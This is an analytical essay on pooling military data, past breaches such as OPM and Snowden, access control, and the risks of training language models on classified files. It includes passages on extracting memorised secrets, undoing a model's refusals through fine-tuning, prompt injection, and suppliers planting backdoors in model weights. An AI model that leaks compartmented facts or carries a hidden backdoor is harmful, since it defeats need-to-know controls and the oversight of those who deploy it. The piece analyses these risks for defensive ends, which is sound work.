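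Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) summarises an investigation by Republican staff of the House oversight committee. They found that 99% of users needed only a password to get onto OPM's network. They also found traces of intruders from July 2012, but OPM did not begin logging traffic in and out of its background-investigation system until March 2014, so the country will never know for certain everything the intruders took. The missing log in the NGC2 prototype could have led to the same uncertainty.

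The OPM personnel files were in a data centre run by the Interior Department, which the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) describes as a shared facility. The intruders reached it through its connection to OPM. They had got in with a contractor's login, and Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support the report because he thought it paid too little attention to contractors. His objection applies with some force to a battlefield network with more than 60 vendors.

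The sums spent after the OPM breach reflect what the government chose to buy and what victims could prove, and they indicate little about the value of the files to a foreign intelligence service. OPM (2015) announced a $133 million contract to protect 21.5 million people against identity theft for three years, and Congress later extended the protection to ten. The two main contracts were worth $340 million and up to $416 million, according to Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026). CyberScoop reported that only about 12% of those offered the larger service had signed up by 2016, and GAO thought the insurance was probably more generous than necessary. A $63 million settlement paid out only $4.8 million, to just over 5,000 people who could show financial hardship.

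One effect of the theft on intelligence became public in 2015, when the Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the American embassy in Beijing. OPM's files covered State Department employees but not CIA officers. The theft still threatened to expose those officers, because China could compare the files with a list of embassy staff and take an interest in anyone who was missing.

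Manning, an intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied war reports and about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a Secret-level network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The cables were on that network because the State Department had agreed to share them with the military. The department cut the connection after the leak, so soldiers lost access to cables that some of them needed. A Pentagon review, made public in 2017, found that releasing the Afghan war reports had no significant strategic impact, but warned of serious harm to informants and other Afghans.

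The figure of 1.5 million in Snowden's case comes from the House intelligence committee, which was strongly hostile to him. It counts documents he allegedly removed from the National Security Agency (NSA), and journalists are known to have received far fewer. The New York Times reported in December 2013 that investigators might never establish the full number, partly because his site in Hawaii lacked the monitoring software the agency had installed elsewhere.

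Teixeira leaked far fewer documents, but those he posted in an online chat group included recent assessments of the war in Ukraine, so the number of documents is a poor guide to the damage. An air force investigation found that superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence his job did not require and had failed to report it properly. A log would have recorded the same behavior, but it would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

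### Harmless data and the Strava map

In November 2017 Strava, whose app records people's runs and bicycle rides, published a world map that combined, without names, all the routes its users had made public. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that the map showed the outlines of military bases. The routes of thousands of joggers blur together in a city, but in a desert where almost nobody except foreign soldiers uses the app, a bright rectangle is a base, and a bright line leading out of it may be a patrol route.

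Removing names did not help because the secret was where the group worked. Averaging over many people hides each individual but makes what they have in common easier to see. The Pentagon banned location-sharing features in operational areas that August. There is no public evidence that anyone used the map to attack a base.

No access rule would have prevented this, because each soldier had shared only a record of a jog and the company itself then published the combined data. A pool of military records can produce similar patterns.

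### A model of pooling

The five cases became famous because they were large, so they don't show how often an account is compromised. A model with invented numbers can still show how much the risk of a breach depends on the way an army arranges its data. Suppose that each user has probability p of being compromised in a given year, either by having a password stolen or by turning traitor, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n users is compromised that year is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated prompt injection attempts. If p is 0.1%, the chance of a breach is 4.9% for a store with 50 users and 99.3% for one with 5,000.

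Suppose an army has 5,000 users and can arrange the same data in three ways. It can keep 100 separate stores with 50 users each. It can pool everything and let every user see all of it, as in the NGC2 prototype. Or it can pool everything but let each user see only one hundredth of it, so that each hundredth has 50 users.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing everything | Average share lost |
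|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate stores | 99.3% | Practically zero | 4.9% |
| One pool, open to all | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| One pool, each user sees a hundredth | 99.3% | Practically zero | 4.9% |

The chance of losing something is the same in every row because the users are the same 5,000 people, of whom about five will be compromised. The rows differ in how much data those five can reach. On these assumptions, pooling the data does no harm if the access rules work perfectly. Most of the risk in Chiulli's findings came from missing rules, not from pooling.

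The result is not very sensitive to the invented 0.1%. If p is ten times lower, the open pool still has a 39% chance of being lost, while the average loss from separate stores falls to 0.5%. The assumption that users are caught independently matters more, because a single phishing campaign could catch users in many stores at once. That would make large losses more likely under all three arrangements.

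The third row also has a drawback that the table leaves out. The pool was built to combine sources, but an analyst who sees only a hundredth of it gains nothing from the rest. If each user sees a tenth of the data instead, each part has 500 readers and the average loss rises from 4.9% to 39%.

### A flaw in the shared platform

The model has so far assumed that thieves get in only through users. A pool also runs on shared software, and a flaw in that software may let an intruder go around the access rules and take everything. If this happens with probability q, the average share lost from the pool with access rules becomes

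q + (1 − q) × 4.9%

With q = 1%, the average is 5.8%. This is hardly a change, but an army that previously had almost no chance of losing everything now has a 1% chance each year.

Separate stores can also have software flaws. If each of the 100 stores has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the average loss is again 5.8%, but spread over many small breaches. Small stores may also be worse maintained. If each has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, they lose 9.6% of the data on average, and the pool seems safer.

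That comparison counts documents. Secrets also arise from combinations, so another measure is the number of pairs of stores whose contents an enemy could combine. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 stores. The pool with the 1% flaw exposes about 61 pairs on average, most of them in the rare year when the whole pool is exposed. The badly maintained separate stores expose about 46, assuming that one enemy obtains all the stolen data. Under the same assumptions about users and flaws, the pool therefore exposes fewer documents but more pairs. An army has a reason to pool its files if it mainly fears losing individual ones, but a reason to keep them separate if it mainly fears an enemy combining their contents.

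A compromised administrator can expose the whole pool, much as a flaw can. Snowden, for example, had an administrator's access. If 20 people need full access to keep the pool running, and each is compromised with probability 0.1%, the chance of losing everything is 2.0%, twice the chance from the flaw. An enemy who wants the whole pool will concentrate on those 20, so their risk is probably higher than an ordinary user's.

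### The case for pooling

Keeping data separate has also contributed to disaster. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The US government did not put the two men on its watchlist until late August 2001, and both were among the hijackers on 11 September. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission blamed a system in which each agency guarded its own files, and recommended that agencies let one another search their databases.

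The example supports sharing, but it doesn't show that a pool would have been enough, because the commission also found that nobody was clearly in charge of the case. In December 2009, after years of reforms, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. A White House review found that analysts already had access to the information they needed but had failed to connect it. That failure is an argument for software that searches the pool.

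The battlefield argument is mostly about speed. In DVIDS's *Army leaders*, a statement from the Army's public affairs office, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll says the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". Public evidence for NGC2's advantage is still limited. Anduril described a live-fire exercise in which one artillery crew struggled with delays while the other fired "in seconds", but Anduril sells the product it was describing. DefenseScoop reported that soldiers at the July exercise found the live tracking of friendly positions useful but said some applications did not show all the data they needed.

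Some of the better arguments for pooling military data concern security. The owner of a single platform can repair a flaw once instead of having to find and repair it on a hundred separate platforms. In a July 2026 audit, the Department of War Inspector General (2026) found inconsistent scanning and late repairs across the Pentagon's networks, and warned that an intruder could use such lapses to move through the networks and reach sensitive mission data. These findings make it fairly plausible that small data stores have more flaws, although the audit did not compare pooled systems with separate ones.

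A single platform also lets administrators shut out a compromised user everywhere at once. An Army official quoted by Federal News Network (2025), on a page sponsored by the identity-management company Okta, said the service has a "kill switch" because it manages all its users together. With separate stores, somebody has to contact every owner, and the thief can keep reading the stores whose owners respond last. The switch is also a target, because an enemy who captured it could lock an army out of its own maps.

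Uniform logging may be the strongest of these arguments. Snowden's site had weaker monitoring than others in the same agency, and a common platform would have made that kind of gap less likely. Such a platform would also let software compare a user's behaviour across the whole pool. It could flag someone who opened 50 files in each of 20 stores, which no single store's owner would notice because 50 files may be ordinary for one store. The NGC2 prototype had the risks of pooled data without this benefit.

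### Access rules attached to each item

The 9/11 Commission expected its critics to worry about leaks. Its answer was to control access to the data and not to the whole network, so that an agency could connect its files without opening them to everyone. Engineers now call one version of this attribute-based access control. Each document carries labels, each user has a record of clearances and duties, and software compares the two whenever the user asks for the document. In the simplest form, user u may read document d only if

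level(u) ≥ level(d), and compartments(d) ⊆ compartments(u)

The second condition requires the user to belong to every compartment named on the document. An officer with a Secret clearance and access to compartment A may read a Secret report marked A, but not one marked both A and B or any Top Secret report. Further conditions can cover nationality, current posting or the security of the device.

This fits the Pentagon's "zero trust" policy, under which being inside a network isn't enough to get access. The DoD CIO defines zero trust as giving access only after checking the user's identity and the rules that apply to each request. The September 2025 prototype did nearly the opposite. The Pentagon has required zero trust across the department by fiscal year 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*.

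No published trial measures how much labelling each item reduces losses from a military pool, but past breaches give a rough idea of where it would help. Teixeira's job was to maintain classified computer networks, which did not require him to read about Ukraine, so rules based on his duties should have stopped most of what he did. Manning's case is more mixed. As an analyst in Iraq, Manning had little need for the quarter of a million cables from embassies around the world that made up about a third of the leak. But more than half of the leak was reports on the war in Iraq, which were part of the job. Snowden was an administrator and might have been able to bypass or change such rules. Agencies need other measures for administrators, such as requiring two people to approve a bulk copy.

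The rules also depend on labels that somebody has to apply. In a pool of ten million documents, labeling one in a thousand too permissively would leave 10,000 open to people who should not see them. Overly strict labels are harder to notice and may be more common, because officials seldom get into trouble for them. Analysts would then be unable to find what they need and might start emailing files to each other.

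Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, described the labelling as unfinished in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He asked how the Army could get attribute-based access control and "tag, and label that data" to protect it as it moves. Old files are a large part of the difficulty because many carry one marking for the whole document and none for its paragraphs. A language model could propose the missing labels, but an enemy who can plant text in a document might also influence its label.

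Combined documents are harder still to label correctly. Software that merges several documents can give the result the strictest classification level and all the compartments of its sources. This works for a paragraph copied from a secret report, but it fails when an unclassified fuel order and an unclassified leave roster together reveal something sensitive, because the result is still labeled "unclassified". An engineer could limit how many kinds of record one user can combine in a day, but this would slow down every legitimate analyst as well as a thief.

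When officers search pooled data through an AI assistant, it matters whose permissions the software checks. If Lantern's language model searches the pool through its own account with access to everything, instead of with the officer's permissions, it in effect has an administrator's access, and 5,000 people can query it. Permission checks do not apply to what a model has memorised in training.

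## Official plans and expert views on training models with classified data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, attributes the information to a US defence official. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents and answer questions about them, but had not been trained on them. The plan would use such documents in training, which would change the models' weights.

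A copy of a company's model would be trained on the classified data in data centres accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well the models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely suppliers because both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon.

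Engineers could also use the unclassified trials to measure leaks at no risk, by planting invented secrets in the training data and then trying to extract them. The press accounts mention only performance tests.

By early December 2026, the Pentagon had not said publicly whether any training on classified data had begun. The closest thing to evidence is in contract documents described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). One document lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. The 27 February agreement extending OpenAI's services to classified networks has the same heading, but the government redacted all the text under it. "Refinement" could mean fine-tuning on classified files or adjusting a model with unclassified examples.

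Nobody has published measurements of leakage from a language model trained on classified files, so the arguments about the plan rest on official intentions, expert judgement and experiments with public data.

### Models already in use

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Starshield AI. MeriTalk reported that more than 1.7 million of the department's over 3 million staff had used it by then. That figure counts unique users, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in, so it does not measure how many people rely on the portal.

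*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both new models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of ChatGPT Mil. Records of these kinds can reveal a secret when combined, and the Impact Level 5 limit restricts what users enter but not what an answer might reveal.

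Separate agreements cover classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI) and the startup Reflection, according to the German broadcaster DW. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* counts eight companies, including Oracle. The deals cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data, but it is unclear which products they include, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An agreement to run a model on a classified network does not by itself permit training it there.

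### Why weights have no compartments

Suppose Lantern's army has one report in compartment A that names an agent and another in compartment B about a unit on the border. In a document store, the two reports stay separate, and software can check an officer's clearance for each.

Now suppose engineers train a language model on both. Each training step changes the same weights:

new w = old w − η(g_A + g_B)

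Here g_A and g_B are the slopes of the loss on the two reports, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, no weight belongs to either report alone. If an officer cleared only for B asks a question, the computer uses all of w to answer it, including whatever the model learned from A. Software can check whether the officer may use the model, but facts inside the weights have no labels for it to check.

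The army could treat the model like a merged document and assign it the highest classification level and every compartment found in its training files. This is safe, but if the files come from ten compartments, only someone cleared for all ten may use the model. Few people would qualify, and those who did could already read the files.

Otherwise the army has to train the model to refuse some users, and further fine-tuning can undo such refusals. The Pentagon also seems to have wanted fewer refusals in general. One of the documents The Intercept obtained defines OpenAI's "Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but later said it was not the final version. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the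 phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards.

The clause was most likely about commercial models refusing military requests, such as ranking targets for air strikes, and not about models refusing to reveal compartmented information. But engineers would have to remove the first kind of refusal while strengthening the second, and nobody has shown publicly that they can do this reliably.

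Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees the main danger inside the Pentagon. According to Engadget's summary of his view, staff could receive information above their clearance, but the secrets would not become public because only the military would use the models trained on classified data. That seems right for everyday use, but it doesn't account for someone stealing the weights or a user passing on what the model reveals.

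### Four designs

The table compares four ways to build an assistant that can draw on secret files.

| Design | What it protects | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | Secrets from people outside the network | Any compartment's facts, to any user | Loss of need-to-know |
| One model per compartment | Each compartment from users of the others | A compartment's facts, if someone steals its model | Many models, each with little data |
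| Retrieval with a clearance check | Each correctly labelled document | Mislabelled files and revealing combinations | The model sees only what the search finds |
| Training with differential privacy | Facts found in very few records | Facts repeated in many records | Less accurate answers |

A single model trained on everything would be the most useful for finding connections. But Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, says that with such a model "Compartmentalization goes out the window" (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). He gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq who asks an assistant for the real names of all the agency's sources in some part of Asia.

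German's article goes further and suggests that the right prompt could reveal the contents of any file used in training. That is too strong, since extraction experiments recovered often-repeated secrets far more easily than those that appeared only once in the training data. An agent's name that appears in a single report might well be safe. But the model's owner cannot easily tell in advance which names are safe, and an agency would presumably not want to test this by letting 5,000 people query the model.

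Training one model per compartment makes it meaningful again to check a user's clearance before granting access, because everything in the model belongs to the same compartment. But an officer cleared for three compartments then has to query three models, and none of them can answer a question that needs facts from two compartments. An army could train a model for every combination of compartments, but n compartments have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten compartments and more than a million for twenty. In practice, it would train models only for the combinations that people hold, and train again whenever a new combination was needed.

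Each model would also have less training data. If 50,000 reports are spread evenly over 20 compartments, each model gets 2,500. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told German that the choice is "kind of a Catch-22". A model trained on enough secrets to be useful to an analyst would also contain too much secret information.

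Retrieval avoids part of this dilemma by keeping the facts out of the weights. In German's example, the Iraq analyst can find out how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, because the library of documents she is cleared to read includes reports on them. If she asks about Chinese weapons, the system finds nothing, because neither her library nor the model contains the material.

These systems often erase the questions and answers at the end of a session. This prevents a later leak, but it can also destroy the record that investigators would need after a false report like the one about the Chinese ship. A protected log that neither ordinary users nor the model can read would be a better compromise, although it would also contain secrets.

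Raymond's company prepares files for these libraries, so he has a commercial interest in the design, but his argument follows from how training works. Retrieval is still limited, because a model that reads ten passages cannot learn the jargon of a whole service or notice a pattern spread across 10,000 reports.

Differential privacy applies equally to all users, so it hides a rare fact even from officers cleared to know it. An army could still use it to train a model in how intelligence reports are written, and supply the facts through retrieval.

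For most questions from staff officers, that combination looks better than training on secret reports directly. Images are different because document search cannot teach a detector to recognise a new launcher; the detector has to be trained on photographs of one. A detector also returns only boxes and labels, so a user can extract much less from it than from a model that writes free text. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon's earlier contracts covered older computer vision models. Good results with satellite images would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of training a chatbot on agents' reports.

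### Whether the benefit justifies the risk

Engadget suggests that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. No public test has compared the answers of such a model with those of a model that looks up the same files instead.

Barnett Koven, who works on AI for the government contractor Accenture Federal Services, argues that "inaction is in and of itself risky", since less cautious competitors will move ahead. In his interview in ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, which his employer sponsored, he also describes a "gun-armor race" in classified AI, in which the cost of defence grows exponentially while the cost of attack grows only linearly. If he is right about the costs, that is a reason to be careful about which secrets go into a model, because the army would have to keep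 defending the weights for as long as the secrets mattered.

Some of the frustration with military AI has little to do with training. One official told Vincent (2026), for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could do in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of agents, inbox access and a way to connect other software to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon could provide all of these without training a model on classified data, though each would give attackers more to exploit through prompt injection.

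Better classification labels would also help. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg said outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", and ordered that AI tools for classifying documents be piloted within 180 days. ExecutiveGov reports that an Air Force notice had described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

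Labelling errors matter for every design that depends on compartments, but they are easier to correct with retrieval than with training. With retrieval, an official who finds a mislabelled report can change its label the same day. If engineers have already trained the wrong compartment's model on the report, they have to retrain the model and track down copies of the old one.

WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a defence law passed by Congress requires the Pentagon to finish a framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements, by June 2027. Training on classified data may start before the framework is finished.

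Another law, by contrast, directs intelligence agencies to share custom models and their weights where feasible, according to Carahsoft's *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by a technology reseller. Sharing saves agencies from paying for the same work twice. But if an agency had trained a model on its own secret files, sharing the weights would amount to sharing some of those secrets, so officials would have to interpret "feasible" narrowly.

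### The supplier as a possible manipulator

Training in a Pentagon data centre would protect the data from outsiders, but it would start from weights that a company had produced elsewhere. A dishonest supplier, or one dishonest employee, could have planted a backdoor in them, and the theoretical results suggest that no inspection is guaranteed to find it.

In 2026 the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic, an American supplier, a security risk. Anthropic's Claude had been among the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, the company asked during contract talks that Claude not be used in fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models too unreliable, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon insisted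 on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits, which had different outcomes.

On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the order to contractors because they violated the rules for administrative decisions and Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

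On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations and rejected its claim of retaliation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report that draws on Reuters. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its own systems, but its contractors may again deal with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had stretched a law written for hostile foreign actors.

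Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the designation, makes the best case for it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to the uncertainty created when the maker of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander needs to know whether a tool will work tomorrow, which is a fair reason to choose another supplier.

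This concern is about availability and is not evidence that anyone tampered with a model. Public accounts of the dispute concern limits on use and mention no backdoor or altered answer. Anthropic stated its limits openly during negotiations. A company's willingness to sign is poor evidence of its honesty, because a supplier that meant to manipulate the Pentagon would have every reason to accept all the terms.

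The Pentagon's other checks on suppliers depend heavily on what the suppliers disclose. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, guidance from October 2026 lets buyers ask how a company trained its model and what controls shape the outputs, but the guidance is meant to enforce factual accuracy and ideological neutrality. The 2025 contracts also had AI companies forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this arrangement rests on the dubious claim that the companies are good at such forecasting.

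Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. That lesson does not depend on who was right about Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws or falls behind. Staff can also put an important question to two models and look into any disagreement.

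But more suppliers mean more companies whose employees could tamper with a model. If each of eight suppliers had an independent 0.5% chance a year of supplying a manipulated model, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 3.9%. A manipulated model would affect only the work assigned to it, so using more suppliers may still be better for integrity overall.

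Using several suppliers is riskier for confidentiality if the Pentagon also trains each model on classified data, because each supplier's weights would then contain secrets. Such training would also make it harder to change suppliers. With retrieval, engineers can connect a different model and leave the documents where they are. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on its secret files, it would have had to repeat the training with a new model and then make sure that every copy of the old weights was destroyed.
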